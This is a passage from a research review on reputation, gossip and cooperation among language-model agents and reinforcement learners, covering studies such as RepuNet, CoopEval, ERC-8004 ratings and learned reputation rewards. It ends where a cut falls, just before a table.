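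The closest other comparison of ratings with text concerns products rather than agents. *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models? (2025)* describes tests of language models that made recommendations using ratings, written reviews or both. On four datasets, the models made larger errors with reviews alone than with ratings alone, and adding reviews to ratings did not reliably help. The researchers suspect that the models failed to use all the information in the text. If agents also ignore details in gossip, detailed messages would be of little use to them.

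### Signals without an agreed meaning

The o4-mini runs suggest why the convention mattered so much. In an example without it, a donor refused to help because no established code guaranteed that it would benefit from a good signal. The recipient then sent 0 to discourage refusals. This was exactly the code the convention would have prescribed, but the donor did not expect anyone to act on it.

To expect a gain from helping, the donor needed to believe only that a 1 rather than a 0 would raise its chance of receiving help next time by just over 20 percentage points. One sentence in every agent's prompt was enough to create that belief in o4-mini, and the experimenters could add it easily because they controlled all the prompts.

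In an open market, nobody can give every agent the same instructions. Xiong, Li and colleagues (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers without a central operator. They collected about 155,000 ratings from three blockchains between late January and mid-May 2026. Each rating consists of a number and two free-form tags that name what the number measures. The standard deliberately does not set a scale for the number.

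On the Ethereum blockchain, 19 ratings had the tag "review". Their median was 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. The mean of 36.5 therefore doesn't reflect either group's opinion, and a good score of 4 out of 5 lowers it. Reviewers were also inconsistent about "reachable", which should be a yes-or-no value but ran as high as 65. On the Base blockchain, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were revenue amounts.

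The designers of ERC-8004 expect users to compare only ratings with the same tag. Xiong and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when reviewers use different scales under one tag. A written review that said "4 out of 5" would avoid the problem, but would make every report a few characters longer. Agents might instead learn what signals mean from their rewards. Lin and colleagues ask whether agents can discover reputation-based cooperation without being told that gossip is valuable.

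In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do with numbers that have no agreed meaning. Two agents running on the same model played one of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each had a cooperative or selfish personality and sent a message before choosing a move. Some pairs wrote in English, while others sent ten numbers of up to three digits. In control conditions, the models produced "random" numbers with no instruction to communicate, the software inserted random numbers of its own, or the agents received no messages. The experiment covered 26,880 games with GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

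The agents tended to use numbers from the payoffs. In the snowdrift game, for example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a player that exploits a cooperator gets 5. When GPT-4o played both sides, the most common exchange was ten 3s from the cooperative agent and ten 5s from the selfish one.

Agents also seemed to respond to the numbers they received. In single-round games, their choices were associated with the other player's numbers in 21 of the 60 cases that allowed a test, compared with none of 53 when the software had inserted noise. Part of this association might arise because the second player saw the first player's numbers before writing its own. The numbers were also not a reliable code. In 18 runs of the stag hunt game, the cooperative GPT-4o agent sent ten 4s and received ten 3s, then cooperated in nine runs and defected in the other nine.

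Whether text or numbers led to more cooperation depended on the model. These are some of the largest differences Buscemi and colleagues report, given as the share of choices that were cooperative.

| Model and game | Personalities | English text | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, last of ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma | One cooperative, one selfish | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3, last of ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma | Both selfish | 0.18 | 0.96 |
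| Claude Haiku 4.5, single prisoner's dilemma | Both selfish | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, single stag hunt | Both selfish | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The first two rows combine all the kinds of numbers, including noise, and the last two include only decimal numbers that agents sent as messages.

The two players of a game sent these messages to each other. The messages were not reports about third parties and no later partner read them, so the experiment can't show which format conveys a reputation better. But it is a reason not to generalise from ALIGN's average over eight models, since another eight might respond to the same change of format in the opposite way.

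### Approval is already a judgement

Even with enough runs, comparing the explained digit with text would not show what the witness's judgement contributes, because both carried a judgement and in no condition did witnesses report only the act. In ALIGN's convention, 1 stands for approval rather than help, and the convention does not specify which norm witnesses should use to decide. A witness that followed stern judging could send 1 about a donor that had refused to help a known defector, while a witness that followed image scoring would send 0.

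Witnesses in the most cooperative populations also had almost nothing difficult to judge. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never refused anyone when it had the convention or text, and o4-mini refused in only 1% to 2% of decisions. A single bit may look sufficient only because witnesses rarely had to distinguish a justified refusal from a selfish one.

Zhu and colleagues also did not measure whether agents' norms aligned. Agents can interpret a digit the same way and still disagree about when to send it.

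### An experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would vary a report's content and format independently. Suppose A refuses to help B, who is in good standing, and later refuses E, a known defector. A witness that considers the second refusal justified would send the following reports. In two-digit reports, the first digit gives the act (1 for helping) and the second gives the judgement (1 for approval).

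| Content of the report | Digits after A refuses B | Digits after A refuses E | Words after A refuses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only | 0 | 0 | "A did not help." |
| Judgement only | 0 | 1 | "A behaved well." |
| Act and judgement | 00 | 01 | "A did not help, and was right not to." |

This gives six conditions, three in digits and three in words. All the agents would know the codes. If judgement is what matters, cooperation should be higher with judgement reports than with act reports in either format. If the wording matters, cooperation should be higher with text than with digits that carry the same content.

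The reports that combine the act and the verdict are included to test norm alignment, since an agent cannot infer a witness's rule from a verdict without knowing the act. The verdict alone might still be enough for cooperation.

The rest of the set-up would also have to differ from ALIGN's.

1. Each population would mix two models that disagree about refusing a defector, as Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the tests by Pires and colleagues.
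2. One agent would always refuse to help, like the secret seventh player in Milinski's experiment. This would create occasions for justified refusal in every run.
3. A bystander would write the reports. In ALIGN the recipient is the witness, so the defector itself would have to announce that refusing it was right.
4. The log would hide the recipient's name in the main conditions. ALIGN's log records who sent each message, and the sender is the recipient, so a careful reader can find out whom the donor refused even if the message is a single digit. Extra runs could reveal the name to see whether agents make use of it.

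The experimenters would then need to measure each agent's assessment rule directly. Before and after the game, they could ask each agent to judge strangers who had helped or refused a good or a bad person, and calculate the four approval rates that Pires and colleagues use. The software can copy an agent together with its memory, so they could question the copy without affecting the game. Wei and colleagues asked their models for a 1 or a 0 and a reason of at most 15 words. Such a reason could show whether the agent had considered the recipient's record.

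At the start, the two models' approval rates would be similar for people who dealt with a good person. For people who dealt with a bad person, the rates in the earlier tests differed by 69 percentage points, both for helping and for refusing. If judgements align norms, these gaps should shrink more after combined reports than after act reports. If cooperation rises but the gaps stay the same, the judgements have only helped agents agree about particular individuals.

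### The cost of longer reports

A one-bit signal takes more than one bit in a log, because the reader has to know whom it is about. In a population of 100, 7 bits are enough to identify each agent, since 2⁷ = 128. A record of the donor, the witness, the round and the verdict takes 7 + 7 + 7 + 1 = 22 bits. At about six characters a word and 8 bits a character, a 30-word message takes about 1,440 bits, or 65 times as much as the record, and a message at ALIGN's limit of 150 words takes about 7,200.

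The saving is smaller for a language model, which has to read the record as text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and three English words make about four tokens. A line such as "Round 12, Kate on John: 1" is roughly 10 tokens long. Replacing the digit with a 30-word message makes it about 50, so the model has to read about five times as much.

The length of each report matters more as the log grows. One hundred agents form 50 pairs a round and write 5,000 reports in 100 rounds. (If no two may meet twice, they run out of partners after 99.) The final log would be about 250,000 tokens long with 30-word messages and 50,000 with digits. If each agent reads the whole log once a round, as a donor or a recipient, the population reads about 25 million reports over the game. This total grows with the square of the number of agents and the square of the number of rounds.

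A long log may also make some agents less cooperative. *The Memory Curse (2026)* reports that some language models cooperated most when they could see only a short history of play, typically no more than five rounds, and less as the history grew. Others cooperated regardless of its length. The study used histories of play rather than gossip, but its results suggest that a longer record doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. More detail may not help either. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found slightly less cooperation when records also covered the past dealings of an agent's partners.

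Zhu and colleagues propose that agents retrieve only the messages about their current partner. After 100 rounds, when each agent has been a donor 50 times, this would cut the reading from 5,000 reports to 50. But if the partner refused ten agents, the donor may need to read up to 50 reports on each of them, up to 500 more in total, to judge whether those refusals were justified. Some of the ten will have refused others, whose records the donor would also have to look up.

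Judgements make this search unnecessary. When each judgement replaces the previous one, a donor needs only the latest judgement of its partner, and 100 bits can store the whole population's reputations.

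## Reputation scores, interaction records and choice of partner

ALIGN's agents all read the same public log. In other systems, agents keep their own scores of one another, or the software gives them a record of what a partner did in earlier games. Some systems also let agents stop dealing with partners they distrust.

### Scores that each agent keeps

RepuNet, a system for groups of language-model agents, combines private scores, gossip and choice of partner. Ren, Fu and colleagues introduced it in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) and presented it at the 2026 AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. Ren also led the Smallville study of norms.

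Each RepuNet agent has a database of opinions about itself and other agents. Each entry describes an agent's reputation in words and gives it a score from −1 to 1.

1. B revises its opinion of A, using the encounter and its earlier opinion. It also revises its opinion of itself.
2. B decides whether to make, keep or cut its link to A. A link means that B is willing to deal with A in future, and A need not have a link to B.
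3. B decides whether to gossip about A, given its memory of the encounter and a description of its own character.
4. If so, B chooses one listener, C, from its network, using the reputations in its database.
5. C summarises the gossip and rates its credibility on a five-point scale. The rating depends on B's reputation with C and on how much earlier gossip C has found unreliable.
6. C revises its opinion of A. If C has a link to A, it decides whether to keep it. C can't make a link to an agent it has never met.

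The language model makes all these decisions in response to prompts, without a formula. Because B tells only C, opinions of A can differ across the population, as in the models of private reputation. The gossip also includes judgements. In one example, David "raised concerns about Elena", who had lost others' trust because her performance was inconsistent.

Ren and colleagues define an agent's opinion of itself as its view of how others evaluate it. The prompt gives the agent its character description, its latest encounter and its previous opinion of itself, but not the scores it has received from others, so an agent with a terrible reputation could still think well of itself.

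### What each part contributed

Ren and colleagues tested 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini in three scenarios, running each scenario five times. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. In the energy scenario, residents decide whether to join a voluntary programme to reduce electricity use, and can reconsider after every five rounds of conversation. In the investment scenario, a trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepts, its money doubles, and the trustee then either honours the agreement or breaks it.

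The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds, with the reported margins of error.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| No gossip | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| Gossip but no stored reputations | 0.46 ± 0.21 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.34 |
| Neither | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.19 ± 0.06 | 0.17 ± 0.08 |

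Removing gossip caused a drop of only 2 to 4 percentage points, about the size of the margins of error. Ren and colleagues infer that direct encounters matter more than gossip. That may be true in RepuNet, where agents can meet the same partners again and links make repeat meetings more likely. In ALIGN, no two agents met twice, so agents could not draw on direct experience of a partner.

Removing the stored reputations lowered cooperation by 47 to 72 points. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation then fell "below 20%", but their figures show this only when gossip was missing too. In the prisoner's dilemma, gossip seems to have raised cooperation by 37 points when agents had no stored reputations and by 3 when they did. Gossip and stored reputations may partly substitute for each other, although the wide margins of error make the size of the effect uncertain.

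No version kept the reputations but removed the choice of partner, so the table can't show how much cutting links contributed. Plots from single runs show agents with high scores forming dense clusters and agents with low scores left with few links. Cutting links can also raise a cooperation rate without changing any agent's behaviour, if defectors play fewer games.

RepuNet also raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with models other than GPT-4o mini, from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the starting level of cooperation depends heavily on the set-up. Without RepuNet, GPT-4o mini rarely cooperated in this experiment, but in ALIGN's version of the prisoner's dilemma it nearly always cooperated even without gossip. The two experiments used different payoffs and described the agents differently.

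The agents' gossip was mostly praise. In the energy scenario, a sentiment classifier rated about 90% of the gossip as positive, and the agents that others discussed most had the best reputations. One agent praised Isabella's attitude more than her actions, citing her "perspective on the program as an empowering opportunity". Such gossip could help a buyer find a good seller, but it would rarely warn of a bad one.

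### Whether the altruists explain the result

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet's designers seeded the population with altruistic agents, so that it doesn't show whether self-interested agents can sustain cooperation.

The agent descriptions that Ren and colleagues published confirm that half the agents were altruists. In the prisoner's dilemma, ten agents are self-interested and often maximise their gains "even at the expense of others", and the other ten are "altruistic and cooperative". The other scenarios have the same split. In the energy scenario, some of the altruists' descriptions also mention the programme favourably.

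But the altruists can't account for the difference RepuNet made, because the populations without it had the same mix. If all ten altruists had kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate without RepuNet would have stayed near 50%. It fell to 9%, so most of them must have stopped. With RepuNet, some self-interested agents cooperated too. In the energy scenario, 17 of the 20 residents (85%) participated, and at least seven of them were self-interested.

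The altruists may still have been necessary. Someone has to cooperate before there is a good reputation to reward, and ten altruists make it much easier for cooperation to start. Zhu and colleagues are therefore right that the experiment leaves their question open. Runs with 20 self-interested agents would help to settle it.

### Dropping a partner instead of refusing it

Roberts's solution to the image-scoring dilemma is to let agents cut their links to known defectors. An agent that can do this never has to refuse to help a defector, so observers can't mistake a justified refusal for cheating.

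Letting agents choose their partners could therefore make simple reports of what an agent did more useful. Two agents that disagree about whether it is acceptable to refuse to cooperate with a defector have less to disagree about if both avoid the defector.

But exclusion can be harder to undo than a refusal. Under simple standing or stern judging, an agent can restore its reputation by helping an agent with a good reputation, but it can't do this if nobody will deal with it. In RepuNet, gossip can end a link but not create one, so if C drops A because of a false report and later hears a correction, C may think better of A but can't restore the link until they meet again.

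### An early experiment with a supplied record

Agents can learn a partner's reputation without messages from other agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), the software gave donors information about their partners.

Twelve agents began with 10 units each and played a donation game for 12 rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. A donor could give any amount, and the recipient got double that amount. After the game, the six richest agents survived into the next generation. Six new agents joined them, each writing its own strategy after reading the survivors' strategies. The process ran for ten generations.

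In a shorter version of the paper, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) say that when the recipient was A, the donor learned how much A had given in its last turn as donor, and to whom. If A's recipient in that turn was B, the donor also learned how much B had given in its preceding turn as donor, and so on, going back at most three rounds. The donor could therefore take some account of context, but saw only one act by each agent in the chain.

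The three models Vallinder and Hughes tested behaved very differently. In the best run of each, the average share of resources that agents donated rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 1.23% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o. Small differences in generosity could have large effects because recipients can pass on what they receive. If everyone always gave everything, the average agent would finish a game with 30,720 units. The plots of average final resources used scales that ran to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

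Results also varied widely across the five runs of Claude and the five of Gemini. Vallinder and Hughes attribute this partly to the strategies the first agents happened to write. GPT-4o's scores declined in every run. Claude's agents were more generous than the other models' agents from the first generation, and the more generous among them were more likely to survive. Letting agents punish others by giving up some of their own resources raised Claude's scores further but did not help the other two models.

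Claude's strategies became more elaborate over the generations, and some took into account how an agent's past recipients had treated others. New agents could adopt such a rule by reading it in a survivor's strategy, so, as in Smallville, the rule spread as explicit text and they didn't have to infer it from verdicts on particular agents. As in ALIGN, though, every population ran on a single model, so its agents may have agreed from the start.

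Zhu and colleagues criticise Vallinder and Hughes's experiment for giving agents centralised access to information about others, and for using a finite game in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. The first criticism is accurate, but the second is weaker because the agents were not told how many rounds there would be, so they could not reason backwards from the last one. The same defence applies to ALIGN's "endless" games, which were also finite.

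ALIGN later replaced the supplied record with messages from witnesses. CoopEval kept the record but used newer models, mixed them in the same population, and compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation.

### Reputation beside repetition, mediation and contracts

For CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash. They ran Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, and told each model to maximise its own points. They left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, which makes a textbook answer harder to recall than in ALIGN.

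The agents played four games.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute to a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each choose a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player receives that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
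- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides whether to share the proceeds.

With repetition, the same players met repeatedly. When reputation was used instead, players changed partners every round and saw records from the last three rounds. A short record covered the partner's own games, and a long one also included the games of its past partners, their past partners and so on. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another round.

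Mediation let players delegate their choice to a mediator, which chose an action based on how many of them had delegated. Contracts let players agree on payments that rewarded or penalised particular actions. For both, the agents proposed designs and voted on them.

The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
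|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, long record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Reputation helped most in the trust game and not at all in the traveller's dilemma. But an investment in the trust game raises the two players' combined payoff from 8 to 20 whether or not the second player shares the proceeds. The average payoff therefore measures how often the first player invested and doesn't measure how often the second player shared.

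Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users switched to whichever models earned the most. Average scores rose to 0.99 or higher under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. They could not do the same calculation for reputation, where a model's payoff depends on a changing set of partners.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that agents may find some mechanisms easier to understand than others. A contract states how it changes the incentives, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With a record, the agent has to work out what the partner's history predicts and how to respond. He warns that the ranking of mechanisms applies to these implementations and might change with others. Contracts and mediation also require more from a market than records do, because somebody has to enforce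 the payments or act for the players.

### Why the longer record did not help

In theory, the longer record should have been more useful. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it can support full cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium if agents follow Sugden's standing rule, which requires agents to know whether a refused partner was in good standing.

But the proof assumes that the record goes back to the beginning, and in the experiments it went back only three rounds. For truncated records, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which does not require the threat of punishment to be credible.

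In a sample record from their prompts, Agent 10 defected against Agent 9 in round 8. The record omits what Agent 9 had done before then, so a reader can't tell whether the defection was justified. The record's 14 lines cover only six games, because the same game can appear under each player and again under their past partners.

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the extra information, or the way they presented it, did more harm than good, and they compare this to people's preference for simple rules when judging reputation. Tewolde adds that the extra history may have been clutter.

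The shorter record's advantage is also less general than it appears from the averages, since nearly two thirds of it comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues tried five combinations of record length and chance of another round. The short record did better in three and the long one in two, and the average payoffs over all five were almost identical, at 1.436 and 1.437.

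Both versions left agents unsure what to expect. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify agents' reasons for their decisions. With a reputation record, agents mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of their explanations, far more than under any other mechanism. They occasionally cited reciprocity under repetition, but never under reputation.

The agents punished defection by defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they rewarded cooperation poorly, cooperating less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An agent has little reason to build a good record if a blank one gets more cooperation. Timing may explain part of this gap, since partners without a history appeared only in the first round, before anyone had defected.

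The agents also seem not to have worked out how useful a reputation would be. A self-interested agent should care less about its reputation when it has fewer rounds in which to use it. But in the prisoner's dilemma with the short record, the average payoff was higher when the chance of another round was 70% (1.54) than when it was 90% (1.32).

None of the records contained a judgement, so each agent had to apply its own assessment rule, and the models' rules may well have differed. Tewolde similarly suggests that the records may have worked poorly because agents had no way to agree on a norm for reading them. CoopEval did not test this, but adding a witness's verdict to each line of the same records would test it directly. Tewolde and colleagues name reputation with explicit norms as future work.

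### A registry that stores a score and a message

The ERC-8004 standard for rating agents on blockchains lets clients combine a signal (a score) with a message (a written account). According to the specification on Ethereum's *ERC-8004* page, a client that has used an agent gives it a score from 0 to 100. The client can add two tags and a link to a file stored elsewhere, along with a digital fingerprint for checking whether the file has changed. The file can identify the task, include proof of payment and hold other information, such as a written account.

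Programs on the blockchain can read the score and tags directly, but a reader who wants the details has to fetch the file. The client can later revoke its feedback. Anyone can attach a response, so an agent with a bad review could show that it had given a refund. Readers can also request the average score from only the reviewers they trust. According to Ethereum, fake accounts can distort the average if it isn't restricted this way.

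The standard's handling of scores has changed as it developed. The August 2025 draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) made the rating optional and kept it in the outside file. The blockchain recorded only that the agent had authorised the client to give feedback. By May 2026, according to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, a number with an adjustable decimal point had replaced the score out of 100. This format fits the ratings that Xiong and colleagues collected, some of which were far above 100.

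The standard doesn't require clients to explain their scores. One client might give an agent a score of 20 for careless work, and another might give it 20 for refusing to deal with a known cheat. The two scores look the same unless the clients also file their reasons, and a program that reads only the average won't take in the reasons even if they do.

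## Learning from rewards alone to send and use signals

The language models in the earlier experiments had been trained on text about gossip and reputation. Researchers use reinforcement learning to test whether agents can discover reputation without such prior knowledge. A learning agent tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that have brought it the most reward.

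In a game with reputations, an agent that learns from rewards alone has to learn what the signals about its partners mean and whom to help. As a witness, it also has to learn which signals to send. This is harder because sending a signal earns no immediate reward. A signal about agent A changes how others treat A, and the witness gains only if that change eventually affects its own rewards.

### Learners that need help to cooperate

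In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) trained groups of ten agents on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give up 1 unit of reward to increase its partner's reward by b. Every agent had a public label, 0 or 1, with no preset meaning. In the first experiments, the software assigned the labels by stern judging, so the agents only had to learn how to respond to them.

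The learning agents mostly learned to refuse. At b = 5, stern judging produced hardly any more cooperation than a rule that labelled everyone 0, and at b = 10 cooperation reached only about 40%. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy others who earn more, predict about 70% at b = 5. Refusing always saves a learner 1, whereas a good label brings little reward at first, because the other learners behave erratically, and none once they have all learned to refuse.

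One remedy was to include a few non-learning agents that always helped partners labelled 1 and refused the rest. At b = 5, two such agents in ten were enough to make the others cooperate reliably. This fits the threshold for the donation game, where helping increases an agent's discounted reward at γ = 0.99 if just over 20% of donors reward it. Two fixed agents are 22% of a learner's nine possible partners.

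The other remedy was a bonus based on how well an agent's strategy would do against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, because some agents treated 1 as the good label and others 0. Either convention works if everyone shares it, but the bonus gave agents no reason to choose the same one. The fixed agents gave them a reason by rewarding only the label 1.

Anastassacos and colleagues then let agents learn to assign the labels too. After each game, a randomly chosen third agent labelled both players and received no reward for doing so. Without help, the learners settled on refusing to cooperate with anyone. When half the population were fixed agents, the learners cooperated with one another 30% of the time. Adding the bonus raised this to 80%.

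Under this last arrangement, the learners came to assign labels by image scoring in 75% of cases. Anastassacos and colleagues describe image scoring combined with helping only good agents as a stable equilibrium. But image scoring gives a self-interested agent no reason to refuse a defector, so the fixed agents and the bonus were probably what kept it stable.

### Learning a rule from public judgements

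In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents see the context of each judgement as well as the verdict. In one of the two games, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting only one. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant.

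Agents can punish each other with a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps. A target hit again soon afterwards loses 10 points. Whenever one agent has another in range, the software records what the first agent sees and whether it fires. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval. All agents receive the whole record, which Vinitsky and colleagues compare to gossip spreading through a community.

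Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a program that predicts from an image of a scene whether the group would disapprove. The agent then gets a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a larger penalty for punishing when it doesn't.

This is directly relevant to norm alignment because the shared data are judgements and their context. An agent here infers a general rule from many judgements and can apply it to an agent nobody has punished yet, whereas an agent in Kawakatsu and colleagues' model copies a judgement about one other agent.

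The classifiers soon predicted punishments accurately. Groups that used them were more likely to converge on one colour and earned more. The number of punishments did not fall in either game, so the gain must have come from agents punishing different behaviour. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Early chance patterns of planting and punishing had become a norm, and the bonus for agreeing with the group kept it in place.

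In the second game, where agents had to clean up pollution, Vinitsky and colleagues also trained agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed. These groups earned more than groups without classifiers but less than groups with the public record. Since the groups with and without the public record had the same bonus when they used classifiers, this is fairly direct evidence that sharing judgements helped.

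None of the agents started with a rule, so the experiment does not show that judgements can reconcile agents with opposing rules. The record was also an imperfect measure of disapproval, because agents sometimes fired at rivals just to get the berries.

A successful norm also removes the examples agents learn it from. Once nobody plants the wrong colour, nobody is punished for it, and a classifier that keeps training may stop classifying that colour as wrong. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers early for this reason. When they let training continue, the group's rewards rose sharply and then fell, but the researchers could not establish that the classifiers' forgetting was the cause. A newcomer would have a similar problem if it had only recent records to learn from.

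### Making reputation part of the reward

LR2, short for Learning with Reputation Reward, has agents learn how to rate one another as well as how to act. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on 400 agents in a grid, each playing repeatedly with its four neighbours. (This is Tianyu Ren, who did not work on RepuNet.) An agent's reputation P, between 0 and 1, is a running average of its neighbours' ratings. The agent learns from the reward

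βE + (1 − β)PE,

where E is its payoff in the game and β is a weight. At β = 0.6, an agent with the worst reputation gets credit for only 60% of what it earned, and one with the best gets credit for all of it.

The next table shows the share of agents that cooperated under the learned ratings and under three fixed assessment rules. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets T and the other player loses 0.33, so a higher T makes defection more tempting.

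| Source of the ratings | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (LR2) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Image scoring | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Simple standing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Stern judging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Tianyu Ren and colleagues conclude that LR2 generally does better than the fixed rules, especially when defection is more tempting. But in their figures, simple standing did worse than LR2 at the two lower values of T and better at the two higher ones. The learned ratings performed almost the same as image scoring. In this game, an agent must either cooperate with all its neighbours or defect against all of them. It can't punish one defector without hurting the others, so there is little justified defection for a more elaborate rule to excuse.

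LR2 also penalises an agent for rating a neighbour differently from how others do. A small penalty increased cooperation, but a large one could reduce it. At T = 1.37, cooperation was lowest when agreement counted as much as the agent's other goal in rating. Agents can avoid the penalty entirely by giving everyone the same rating, which would make the ratings useless.

Agents needed reputation in their reward to cooperate in harder games. When Tianyu Ren and colleagues let agents see reputations but removed them from the reward, 95% cooperated in a mild prisoner's dilemma, but none did in a harder one where LR2 reached 98% cooperation. Cooperation also depended on nearly all agents having the reputation-based reward. At T = 1.30, it fell from 82% to 35% when a tenth of the agents were rewarded only with the game's payoff, and to zero when three tenths were.

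Lin and colleagues object that LR2 builds in the result it is supposed to demonstrate, that a good reputation is worth having. Their own learner receives only the game's payoff as its reward.

### Tracing a reward back through a reputation

In Lin and colleagues' version of the donation game, a donor chooses an amount a between 0 and 1, loses ca and gives the recipient ba. The recipient then sends a signal between 0 and 1, which becomes part of the donor's public record. The signals initially mean nothing to the learner.

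Suppose A gives a to B, and B sends a signal σ about A. The signal changes A's reputation s, and C later reads that reputation and gives A an amount x. A's total payoff from these two meetings is

R = −ca + bx.

To decide whether to give B slightly more, A needs the gradient of R, which is the rate at which R changes as a changes:

dR/da = −c + b × (dσ/da) × (ds/dσ) × (dx/ds).

- −c is the immediate cost of giving more.
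- dσ/da is how much B's signal rises when A gives more.
- ds/dσ is how much A's reputation rises when the signal does.
- dx/ds is how much more C gives when A's reputation is higher.

If c = 1, b = 10 and the last three rates are 0.8, 0.25 and 1, the gradient is −1 + 10 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 1, so A should give more. If B uses stern judging and has a bad reputation, a larger gift lowers its signal, so the 0.8 becomes −0.8. The gradient is then −3, and A should give less. A can therefore learn to treat the two cases differently without being told what a bad reputation is.

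The full calculation adds up the effects on everyone who later meets A. It also includes indirect effects, since A's reputation may affect how others treat A, how witnesses judge those others for it, and so on. Lin and colleagues call the result the reciprocity gradient. Standard reinforcement learning uses only the rewards that follow an action, and it is hard to separate the effect of one gift on those rewards from the effects of everything else that happened.

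Signals also have a gradient. If A sends a higher signal about D, D's reputation rises, and the gradient measures how much this eventually changes A's own payoff, if at all.

### Building models of the other agents

A can't see the rules by which B and C act, so it has to estimate these rates from their public behaviour.

1. A plays a batch of games and records the other agents' gifts and signals, along with the reputations they responded to.
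2. For each of the others, A trains one small neural network to predict its gifts and another to predict its signals.
3. A holds these models fixed and replays the recorded sequence of meetings with the models in place of the real agents.
4. It calculates the gradient through the replay, adjusts its own behaviour and repeats the replay several times before playing more real games.

The models are reliable only for situations that A has seen. If A always cooperates, it learns little about how a stern judge treats someone with a bad reputation. So in the tests against stern judges, Lin and colleagues first had A act at random for 100 episodes. Even then, the replays overestimated A's payoff by about 1 unit per meeting, though A still learned from them.

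### What the learner learned

The learner's best result came in a population of three, with one agent that always refuses and another that is more generous when its own reputation and its partner's are high. Both of these agents send signals according to simple standing. With b = 10 and c = 1, the learner averaged 2.225 per meeting over 20 runs, 99% of the full-cooperation reference of 2.25.

The reference value is the learner's average reward if it and the generous agent always help each other and the defector neither gives nor receives help. The learner meets each of the two as both donor and recipient, so the average is (10 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2.25. In all 20 runs, the learner came to give to agents with good reputations, refuse those with bad ones, and send higher signals about donors that gave more.

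Three standard methods reached only 69% to 80% of the reference, and their agents behaved the same way regardless of reputation. Lin and colleagues say in one part of the paper that these agents almost never gave and in another that they always gave, so it is unclear which is correct.

The next table compares this result with others from the same method.

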